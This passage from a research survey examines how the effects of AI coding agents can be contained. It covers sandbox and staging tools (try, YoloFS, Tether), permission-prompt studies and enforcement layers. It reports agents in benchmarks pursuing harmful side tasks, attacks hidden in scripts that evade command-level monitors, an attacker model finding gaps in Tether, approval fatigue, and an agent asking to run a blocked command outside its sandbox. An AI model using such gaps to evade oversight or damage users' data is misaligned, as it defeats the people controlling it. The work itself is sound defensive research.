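Rust is also a favourable case, because its strict rules make programs easier to analyse. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals. The analyser can't examine what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services. For shell commands, the prototype runs the command, keeps its file changes temporary and checks them when it ends, instead of predicting them. For web services, it can only allow or block whole domains, so it can't let an agent read posts on a social network without also letting it publish them.

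The approach suits tools with fixed code and a narrow purpose, which leaves a large gap for coding agents. The shell caused much of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' reports, and for shell commands the prototype has to rely on its sandbox.

### Three classes of reversibility

Wei and Xiong don't treat all effects in a grant alike. They sort them by how easily someone can undo them:

| Class | Effects | Authority required |
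|---|---|---|
| R | Reads, which they consider trivially reversible | A standing grant is enough |
| C | Writes that another action can undo, at some cost | A standing grant is enough |
| I | Disclosures, physical actions, and spending that nobody can practically reverse | Fresh human approval, with more than one party involved |

This would focus approval prompts on the effects that matter most, which is sensible because people quickly tire of prompts. But the classes are hard to apply to coding agents.

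When an agent uses a remote model, every file it reads is also disclosed to the model's provider. A policy that required approval for each disclosure would therefore require it for every file the agent opens, which would make the agent impractical. A workable system would have to allow disclosure to the provider in general but make exceptions for passwords and keys, so it would need a way to locate them.

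Whether a write like `git reset --hard` is reversible depends on which copies of the data exist when it runs, so it can't be settled in a contract written in advance. A harness could check for a copy, or make one, before it treats a deletion as reversible.

The distinction matters because most of the incidents and exploits in Zhong and colleagues' study were writes or deletions. In most of the cases where users lost work, a system that put all writes and deletions in class C would not have asked for new approval.

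### What remains unmeasured

Wei and Xiong have specified their model but haven't measured it in deployment. They compared it with 55 existing systems and found none that covers all of its parts. They also propose six measurements, which nobody has tested at scale. These include the share of granted effects that a task uses, the number of effects that occur outside the grant, and the number of approvals a user sees per completed task. A low share of used effects would indicate that grants are too broad, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

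The check should be fast, since its running time grows only with the number of calls and the length of the grant. It takes more work to write and sign contracts, update them with each new version, and keep the ledger running. Wei and Xiong don't estimate how much work this is, but they warn that if it is too much, people will ignore the model in practice.

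## Can effects be observed before they are made permanent?

A computer can run a command whose effects nobody can reliably predict, such as `make test`, on a private view of the files and record what it changes. A person or a program then decides whether to keep or discard the changes. Security researchers had tried this with untrusted programs by 2003. Three systems from 2026, `try`, YoloFS and Tether, can do it for the commands that agents run. `try` shows the changes to the user, YoloFS also shows them to the agent, and Tether checks them against a written policy.

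### Working on a copy

Copying the whole disk before every command would take far too long. A technique called copy-on-write copies only the files that the command changes. On Linux, the usual tool for this is OverlayFS, a filesystem that combines two layers into one view. The lower layer holds the real files and stays untouched, while the upper layer starts empty and collects the changes. Suppose a script edits `notes.txt` and deletes `old.txt`:

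1. The script opens `notes.txt` for writing. OverlayFS copies the file to the upper layer, and the script edits the copy.
2. The script deletes `old.txt`. OverlayFS leaves the real file alone and puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer, which hides the file from view.
3. The script lists the folder. It finds the new `notes.txt` and no `old.txt`, just as it would after a normal run.

When the script ends, the upper layer contains one edited file and one whiteout. To discard the changes, the system deletes the upper layer. To commit them, it moves the edited file into place and deletes the real `old.txt`.

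The record is the same whether the script deletes the file with `rm`, Python or a compiled program. It also reflects the state of the disk at the time, including any links. In the September case, it would have shown the deletions in the live project before any became permanent. But that developer used Windows, and all three systems run only on Linux.

### Reviewing changes with `try`

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, present a tool from Brown University and three other universities. Users put `try` in front of any command, as in `try make test`, and don't need administrator rights. (The version for anonymous review called the tool `ef`.) It works in three stages:

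1. `try` builds a private view from the user's real files and an empty upper layer. It adds a new `/proc` and a few harmless devices, such as `/dev/null`.
2. The command runs in this view, together with every process it starts.
3. `try` lists the files that the command added, changed or deleted. The user can apply all of the changes, none of them, or only some.

In one of the paper's examples, a language model wrote a script that should clean up the folder containing the script. If someone runs it from the wrong place, the folder lookup fails and the script deletes everything the user has permission to delete. Under `try`, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` on the list of deletions and can refuse.

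`try` can also keep a command's changes without applying them and run the next command on top of them. This suits agents, since their commands often build on each other. The user can choose which changes to apply, but a new file can't be added if the user rejects the new folder it belongs in. `try` warns about such conflicts.

The researchers measured the overhead in 25 benchmarks. In 20 of them, commands took between 1.0 and 8.3 times as long with `try` as they did normally. The slowdown was greatest for very short commands such as `cp`, because setting up the view takes roughly the same time whatever the command does. A command that did almost nothing took 165 milliseconds. Five scripts written by ChatGPT took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as usual.

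The other five benchmarks used commands with a dry-run mode, which reports what the command would do without doing it. `try` took 4.9 to 82.6 times as long as the dry runs, but still averaged only 0.26 seconds. In one case its report was more complete, because the dry run of the copying tool `rsync` left some effects out of its log file. An agent often waits several seconds for the model's next reply, so most of these delays would hardly matter.

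Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to catch everyday mistakes and accidents, not malicious programs that know about the tool and try to evade it. Even a simple attack can succeed if it only needs to read data. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, the earlier version of the paper, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe a real case in which the installation script of a JavaScript package, `eslint-scope` 3.7.2, read the user's login tokens and sent them over the network. Discarding the installed files wouldn't have got the tokens back. `try` can hide chosen files from a command or turn off its network access, but the user has to think of this beforehand.

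The private view also differs from the real computer. Programs inside it appear to run as the administrator and can write to read-only files, so a command that would normally fail may succeed in the trial. They can't switch to another user account or send signals to processes outside the view.

Some students have already wrapped whole agent sessions in `try` and inspected all the changes before committing them. The user makes a single decision at the end, but the agent learns nothing from the record of changes while it works.

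### YoloFS: snapshots for the agent

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, a filesystem in the Linux kernel, to give the agent this information. Every command the agent runs accesses the whole disk through it. YoloFS stages all changes until the user commits or rejects them, and the agent can't commit its own work.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can find out what went wrong, and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

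OverlayFS can also store snapshots, but only by stacking layers, so looking up a file takes longer with every snapshot. In the researchers' test, it failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS instead keeps a single table in memory that records where the current contents of each changed path are, and it writes the history to a separate journal. Renaming a file also takes less work, because YoloFS changes an entry in the table, whereas OverlayFS copies the whole file.

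Since reading can't be undone, YoloFS controls it in advance with rules on paths. A rule can allow all access, allow only reading, require the user's approval for writing, require approval for any access, or deny access. A folder's rule applies to everything in it unless a file or subfolder has its own rule. When a command needs approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer for this one access or set a rule for the future, and the program then resumes. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

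Bubblewrap and Landlock don't let anyone observe a command's effects before they become permanent, because the rules have to be set before the command starts. A process under Landlock can add restrictions later but never remove any. If a build needs access to one more folder, someone has to change the rules and run the build again.

In the example of the malicious dependency, `cargo build` would start without a prompt. By default, YoloFS prompts the user before a command opens anything in their home folder, so a prompt would appear when the build script tried to read the SSH key. If the user refused, the key would stay secret. YoloFS would then report the refused access to the agent along with the staged changes, and the agent could return to the snapshot from before the build and choose a different dependency.

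### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent that can see a command's effects will undo the harmful ones. They wrote 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines each and asked the agent to do a routine job in each, such as formatting the code or cleaning up build files. The command for the job also did unannounced damage, such as deleting source code or resetting the configuration. In three projects, the damaging code was in a single readable script. In five, the command reached it through a build file or a chain of scripts, and in three, it was in a compiled program without source code.

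The researchers ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS and compared it with three other agents. They didn't prompt the agents to look for damage.

| Agent | Model | Damage done | Asked the user first | Command did not run | Agent undid the damage | Left for the user to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
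| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | – | – |
| Copilot CLI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 9 | 0 | 2 | – | – |

Codex's sandbox blocked each command, so Codex looks safe here. Codex then requested permission to run the same command outside the sandbox. These requests wouldn't have helped much, because they showed the command but not the damage it would do.

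With YoloFS, Claude usually noticed when the changes didn't fit the task. In one project it ran a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, and saw that two files had disappeared. It judged this unusual for a linter and restored the previous snapshot. In the three projects where it accepted the damage, the changes looked like part of the task. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.

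The real files were unharmed in all 11 projects, but in those three cases they would stay that way only if the user rejected the changes, and the experiment didn't include any users. The list of changes is short enough to read in such small projects, but it can be much longer in a real one. The earlier version of the `try` paper reports that installing each of four JavaScript packages created between 7,391 and 8,565 files. A user who approves prompts without reading them probably won't read a list that long either.

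The models all date from the winter of 2025–26, and their makers have since released several newer ones. These may do better both with and without YoloFS, so the gap could be larger or smaller today.

### 112 routine tasks

The second experiment measured how often the agents interrupt the user. Each of the 112 tasks was one ordinary operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file. The path was inside the project, outside it, or behind a symbolic link. A test program played the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" whenever it could. The agents and models were the same as before.

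| Measure | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Tool calls per task | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| User interactions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| – inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| – outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

YoloFS interrupted the user less than half as often as plain Claude Code, and the difference in completed tasks is too small to mean anything. Most of the reduction came from inside the project, where YoloFS doesn't ask because the user can reject the changes later. Codex interrupted the user just as rarely with an ordinary sandbox that lets commands write to the project, but YoloFS also lets the user undo what happened there. The count seems to leave out the final review, since it includes only the points where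 an agent can't continue without the user.

Permission prompts about paths are easier to turn into lasting rules than prompts about commands. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in a file, it wrapped the edit in a script with error checks and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would have let Codex use that command to edit any file. A YoloFS rule for the file's path would have covered only that file, whatever command the agent used next.

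YoloFS slowed work only slightly. It read and wrote large files at speeds within 2% of those of ext4, the standard Linux filesystem. In a test that built the Linux kernel and worked through a series of changes to it, YoloFS added 3.5 seconds, which it needed at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Tether: labels that travel with data

Rules on paths can't follow data from one file to another. If an agent may read a confidential file and may also upload a report, it can copy the first into the second. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address this with a system from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, published in November. Tether builds on the design of `try`, but a program makes the decision:

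1. Tether runs the command on an OverlayFS layer and records its system calls with `strace`, a standard tracing tool.
2. If the command sends something over the network, a local proxy holds the request back.
3. Tether translates the recorded system calls into a short list of abstract actions.
4. It checks these actions against a policy. If they pass, the proxy forwards the request and the command continues.
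5. When the command ends, Tether commits its file changes if the policy allows every action, and otherwise discards them.

Tether uses 11 abstract actions: read, write, create, delete, copy, combine files, download, upload, send, receive, and gain privileges. When a process writes to a file, Tether records a write if the process has read no other files, a copy if it has read one, and a combination if it has read several. System calls don't show how a program computed its output, so Tether over-approximates, as an effect contract does, by treating anything a program writes as if it may contain anything the program read earlier.

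Each file has a label of Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order. The user or an administrator sets the first labels, and Tether updates them after each action. A copy takes on the label of its source. The agent has a label too, because whatever a command prints enters the model's input. When an agent with label *T* reads a file *r* with label σ(*r*), the agent's label becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*), where ⊔ means "the higher of the two". A simple policy might allow the agent to upload *r* to an outside site only if *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) is Public.

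In the paper's example, a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, is labeled Sensitive, and every other file is labeled Public. The agent may upload status reports to GitHub.

| Step | Command | Abstract action | Label of the file that receives or supplies the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Upload | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Copy | Sensitive | Allow |
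| 3 | Upload `report.txt` | Upload | Sensitive | Refuse |
| 4 | Copy a public template to `status.txt` | Copy | Public | Allow |
| 5 | Upload `status.txt` | Upload | Public | Allow |

Steps 1 and 3 have identical command text, so no filter on that text could allow one and block the other. Step 2 doesn't raise the agent's own label, because `cp` prints nothing and the inventory never reaches the model. Step 5 therefore still works. If the agent had displayed the inventory, the simple policy would have blocked every later upload to an outside site.

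The label also persists through any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, an Amazon system that checks an agent's requests against a log of earlier events. Dogwood doesn't keep labels, so its rules have to describe each route the inventory could have taken to the report. With *m* kinds of action that copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. For three kinds of action and up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies would still get through. A broader Dogwood rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block step 5.

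### What Tether's proofs cover

The researchers wrote their policy in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved seven guarantees for it. One is that data labeled Secret never reaches the agent's input, however long the session lasts. The proofs are about abstract actions, so they hold on a real computer only if Tether translates the system calls correctly. Wei and Xiong's theorem similarly depends on complete contracts.

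To look for mistakes in the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations and compared Tether's record with the true one. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash act as an attacker in ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% against the first version of Tether to zero by the third, after the researchers had fixed gaps such as missed hard links (additional names for the same file). Ten tasks can't rule out other gaps, but the researchers can permanently fix each one that testing reveals.

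### Results on recorded sessions

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration in 88 Linux containers, and LinuxArena has ten larger environments modelled on production software. In the harmless sessions the agent only does its assigned job, and in the others it also pursues a harmful side task. The researchers replayed each session step by step and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model judges each command. They ran Auto Mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy in its instructions.

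| Sessions blocked | Tether | Auto Mode, default | Auto Mode with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, 199 attacks | 199 (100%) | 173 (86.9%) | 164 (82.4%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, 218 harmless | 5 (2.3%) | 77 (35.3%) | 32 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena, 145 attacks | 145 (100%) | 142 (97.9%) | 143 (98.6%) |
| LinuxArena, 1,372 harmless | 69 (5.0%) | 78 (5.7%) | 23 (1.7%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, because the command line doesn't show what a script does. But on LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy blocked fewer harmless sessions than Tether and missed only two attacks.

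Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files such as `/etc/passwd` that the task hadn't asked for, often during package installation. Another seven came from connections to sites the task hadn't mentioned. The researchers reasonably consider both kinds of refusal correct under the policy, but a user who wanted the package would still be annoyed. The last 17 came from reading sensitive files. A search through the whole disk opens every file on it, and Tether then treats the agent as if it had read them all.

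These false-alarm rates would probably be higher on unfamiliar work, because the researchers, with a language model's help, refined the policy on benchmark sessions until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. Attacks are also much rarer in practice than in a benchmark. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, Tether's overall false-alarm rate of 4.7% would produce about 47 false alarms for every attack.

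The perfect score on attacks applies only to sessions that Tether can follow from beginning to end. The researchers left out sessions that they couldn't replay, for example because they couldn't simulate an outside service. They also left out two kinds of session that Tether can't fully judge:

| Reason for leaving the session out | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| The harm lies in the meaning of the content, such as a malicious change to code the agent may edit | 28.2% | 22.1% |
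| The session uses background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

The paper gives these shares without the underlying counts and doesn't make clear whether they cover all replayable sessions or only those outside the main test. If they cover all of them, the main test included about a third of the first benchmark and a sixteenth of the second. Tether can still detect the sessions in the second row and block them or ask the user. But a rule that stops all background processes also stops an agent from starting a test server, and the researchers don't report how many harmless sessions it would interrupt.

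The comparison with Auto Mode also favours Tether, because it leaves out the sessions where a model's judgement of the content would have mattered most.

### Effects that a private copy cannot contain

Discarding a command's changes can't take back what the agent has read, so all three systems have to act before a file's contents reach the agent. `try` can hide the file, YoloFS can prompt for permission to read it, and Tether can keep its contents out of the agent's input. Each method works only if someone has identified the sensitive files, or at least the folders that contain them.

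A request to a remote service changes something on another computer, where no local layer can hold the change back. `try` lets such requests through unless the user turns off the network for the whole command. YoloFS covers only files, and Zhong and colleagues describe protecting other interfaces as complementary work. Tether can delay a request but can't recall it once it is sent. Suppose a release script uploads a new version of a package and then edits a protected file. Tether would discard the file changes, but the package would already be public. Returning to a snapshot can cause a similar problem, because an agent that repeats its work may send the same email twice.

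Tether also can't read most of what leaves a real computer. It inspects unencrypted web requests, but decrypts encrypted ones only for the simulated services in its tests. The researchers suggest adding a proxy that decrypts all web traffic, but that proxy would have access to every password that passes through it.

Databases often run as separate servers that started before the agent's command. If `make test` sends such a server a command to delete records, the server changes its own files outside the private view, and the deletion doesn't appear in the list of changes. Tether can block the connection, but it can't follow data through a query. Some databases are single files, and a private view can stage changes to those. But if a live site adds records to the real file in the meantime, committing the agent's copy would overwrite them. YoloFS leaves such conflicts to other tools.

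The changes a background process makes are hard to review because the process has no clear end. Tether pauses any process that outlives its command, then resumes or stops it according to the policy. Tether cannot observe what a resumed process does, because tracing ends with the command.

Copy-on-write also requires stored contents that the system can copy, which many devices and pseudo-files lack. A command to a graphics processor or a change to a kernel setting takes effect immediately. `try` avoids part of the problem by leaving most devices out of the view, but Lamprou and colleagues still list pseudo-filesystems and physical devices among the tool's limitations. Two Linux features, shared memory and the fast input/output interface `io_uring`, let programs move data without the system calls that Tether records. Tether blocks both, which can break programs that rely on them.

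Some harm begins only after the user has accepted the changes. In the case of the 50 voice samples, a list of staged changes would have shown only an edited script, with all the samples still in place.

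## Can users set rules by consequence?

Effect contracts, private copies and Tether's labels all require someone to say which effects are acceptable. Most users know whether they want an agent to spend their money or delete their photos. It is less clear whether they can turn those wishes into rules that work.

### Android's broad headings

Android users faced a similar task fifteen years ago. Before installing an app, they saw a list of the permissions it requested and could accept them all or cancel. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. To keep the list short, Android grouped them under large headings such as "Your personal information", with a more specific label in small type below.

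In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. 15% fully understood "Modify/delete SD card contents", which let an app read and change other apps' files on the memory card.

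The headings caused many of the mistakes. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Of the people who saw it, 35% correctly said the app could place calls, but 32% thought it could charge their credit card. That heading names a consequence in plain language, so plain language isn't enough. Many people relied on the heading, which was broader than the permission below it.

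Participants also struggled to tell what an app couldn't do. When the researchers asked whether an app they used could send text messages, only nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. To rule out texting, they would have had to know that it had its own permission. Felt and colleagues recommended describing risks instead of resources, and shortening the list of permissions until people could remember it.

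### Approving commands one at a time

Coding agents ask for permission while they work, so the user knows what the task is. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of existing designs, reports that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, like `cargo build`, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

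People who answer many similar prompts also stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. But the software vendor Hyrax reports that in a test Anthropic ran, only 143 of 1,053 testers blocked a dangerous command when a prompt for it appeared. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it used the comparison to justify making the classifier the default, but the gap is very large.

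Users do seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of the ones Claude Code proposes, according to Hyrax. A plan describes the work in roughly the terms the user would use, which probably makes it easier to judge than a command.

Programmers' habits of reviewing code don't carry over to commands either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

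Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

These are self-reports, and it can be sensible to skim a familiar request. Still, approving a command differs from reviewing code because the user has to predict what the command will do, often while busy with something else, rather than read finished lines. Respondents who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents preview an action's changes in a similar form.

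### Prompts that state the consequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested better prompts on 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer saw one kind of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one example, an agent wants to send `report.csv` to an auditor who should receive only summary totals. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows.

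| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

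Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final step only reorganised that information and may have had no effect. The adjusted rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower after this step, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

Even with the best prompt, participants approved a quarter of the harmful requests, and they had only 12 to judge. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. Few users would put up with that, which is a good reason to settle some decisions before the agent starts.

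### Four rules for a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Ting Yan tested whether people without a professional software background could set rules by consequence.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and derived three dimensions from them. The first is the type of action, such as reading, modifying, deleting, sending or spending. The second is whether the tool handles sensitive data, such as health, financial or location data. The third is whether the action affects only the user's environment or also other people, money or the physical world. A single dimension wouldn't be enough, because an action such as reading a bank record is only a read but involves sensitive data.

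Asking users about every combination would have required a long list, so Yan reduced the list to four plain categories. For each category, participants chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act. They then supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions, and the other seven went beyond those tasks.

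| Category | Required actions | Overreaching actions | Participants who chose "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Book an airport ride | Buy travel insurance; buy a lounge pass | 31 of 35 |
| Send or publish information | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; invite a colleague to a meeting | Call the airport; post publicly about the trip | 31 of 35 |
| Delete something | Discard a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old timesheet | 29 of 35 |
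| Access private information | None | Read bank transactions; read private messages | 23 of 35 |
| No category | Search the inbox; add a calendar event; correct another; look up a travel time; draft an itinerary | None | No rule; ran automatically |

Yan compared these 35 people with two other groups, for a total of 113 participants. One group approved or denied every action. In the other group, a model let eight actions run and asked the participant about the remaining ten.

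| Measure | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules had the weakest protection, but only its difference from the first group was still statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the required actions.

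The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically.

People who reviewed every action from the start let through only 40% of the overreaching ones. Selection may explain part of the difference, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the more lenient participants answered them. But the group with rules also let through more overreaching actions overall, so selection can't explain all of it. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The study can't show whether it did, but participants in all three groups felt about equally in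 control.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for the three categories that mixed wanted and unwanted actions. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride, while permission to spend would have let the agent buy the unwanted lounge pass. A price limit wouldn't have helped, because any limit that allowed the $35 ride would also have allowed the unwanted purchases, at $12 and $25. For private information, "never" would have blocked both unwanted actions without blocking any wanted ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that the day's tasks wouldn't require any private data.

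The money and the messages weren't real, and people might be more careful with their own. They might also get better at setting rules after using them for a few weeks.

### Between four categories and 134

The five actions without a category did no harm in the experiment because they were all part of the assigned tasks, but they show gaps in the four categories. Searching the inbox exposes personal messages, yet only reading private messages without being asked counted as access to private information. The two actions differ mainly in whether the user had asked for them.

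Correcting the calendar event overwrote existing data, which none of the four categories covers. For a coding agent, this would be a serious gap, because the incidents and exploits in Zhong and colleagues' study involved writing to files even more often than deleting them. A fifth category, "change something", would close the gap. But it would also cover most of what a coding agent does, so users would have to allow all such changes or answer frequent prompts.

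The software could ask the user about every action that no rule covers. Yan's working prototype does this, although the version in the experiment didn't. Asking is the safer default, but each gap in the rules leads to more prompts.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. More than half wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Some decisions seemed easy to make in advance. Sixty-two percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. Only 23% ruled out deletion, partly because people care whether they can restore what the agent deletes. Wei and Xiong's reversibility classes are based on the same property.

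People don't always stick to such refusals, though. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants about examples of each kind of action. When participants had said "never" to an example but set the rule to "ask", they later approved 24 of the 56 matching actions.

The Android studies suggest that a very long list wouldn't work either, because hardly anyone would read it. A short list with narrow exceptions looks more promising. For instance, a user could allow messages to one colleague and have the agent ask about everyone else. Users could add exceptions as the agent works, as YoloFS users do with path rules, so they wouldn't have to think of them all beforehand. Yan recommends exceptions of this kind but hasn't tested them.

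### Leaving the sorting to a model

A language model could at least sort tools into categories. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 do this from each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and compared the results with labels from three people. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model chose exactly the same set of action types as the people for 69% and the same main type for 90%. Sorting tools into broad read, write and administrator permissions reproduced the full set for only 17% of all 120 labeled tools, compared with 72.5% for the model.

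When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the model's errors let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Asking the user whenever the model's confidence was low reduced this only to 11%, because most of the errors were made with high confidence. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so the error rate might be lower on an ordinary selection. Like MCP's hints, though, the model's labels describe a whole tool rather than a single call.

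A model can also judge individual actions. In the group where a model decided when to ask, it was given the user's task and flagged all seven overreaching actions, along with three required ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from a simulation that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. Most of these prompts did matter, but participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions.

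A model could also learn the rules from a user's earlier decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026), asked 205 people which data they would share in various situations and built a system to predict their answers. The system was right 85% of the time overall and 94% of the time for high-confidence predictions. Without the person's earlier decisions, it was right 67% of the time.

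Those participants answered questions about their preferences, whereas a coding agent would mostly have a record of hurried approvals. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. A model trained on their approvals would count clicks made out of fatigue as consent. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

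The user's instructions for the current task are probably a better source of rules. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that compares an agent's actions with restrictions such as "summary totals only". With the restrictions, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without them, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A model could turn such instructions into rules and show the rules in the agent's plan, since people seem to read plans more carefully than commands. None of these studies tested this approach.

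## At which layer should an effect-based policy be enforced?

Each layer of the system has only part of the information needed to check an action's effect against a rule such as "send the summary only to my manager." The harness receives the user's request and every tool call, but it can't track what a script does after it starts. The kernel handles every file and connection the script opens, but it has no information about the script's purpose. If the script contacts a mail service, only that service can determine which message will go to which person.

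### The reference monitor and the semantic gap

The standard test for a security check dates from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is the component that examines each request from a program and allows or rejects it. It has to meet three criteria:

- Programs can't bypass it.
- The programs it governs can't tamper with it.
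- It is small and simple enough for someone to verify that it works.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) applies these criteria to defences for agents. A rule in the model's instructions fails all three, because the model may ignore it, text from a web page may override it, and nobody can prove how the model will respond to it. A harness hook that intercepts tool calls meets the first two and partly meets the third. An operating-system sandbox meets all three, but only for the actions it covers.

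A monitor can meet all three criteria and still be unable to express the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls this the semantic gap. People state a policy at one level of abstraction, but the system can enforce it only at another. On an ordinary computer, the kernel controls which folders a browser may write to, and the browser controls which cookies it sends to which website. The kernel couldn't control the cookies, because it has no representation of them, or of "sensitive data" or "my manager".

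System calls also don't show an action's purpose. *AgentKernel* (2026) gives the example of two file writes with identical system calls, one based on sound reasoning and the other on a false memory that an attacker planted.

### What each layer can inspect and stop

| Layer | What it can inspect | What it misses | When it can stop an action | Can it undo one? | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
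| Model's instructions | The task and everything the model has read | What programs do once they run | Before the call, if the model complies | No | Any system |
| Harness | The request and each tool call's arguments | What a command does after it starts | Before the call | Usually only changes by its own tools | Any system, but one product |
| Shell filter | The text of a command | Scripts, variables and child processes | Before the command starts | No | Depends on the shell |
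| Filesystem | Every program's access to the files it manages | Network traffic and changes in other services | Before each access, or before changes become permanent | Yes, if it stages changes | One operating system |
| Kernel | Files, processes and connections | Purpose, and the content of encrypted messages | Before or just after an operation | Not by itself | One operating system, often recent versions only |
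| Virtual machine | Traffic and shared folders at its boundary | Most of what happens inside | When something crosses the boundary | Yes, except in shared folders and outside services | Same guest system on different computers |
| Remote service | Requests that affect its own data | The user's computer and the reason for the request | Before it carries out the request | Sometimes, for its own data | Any client, but one service |

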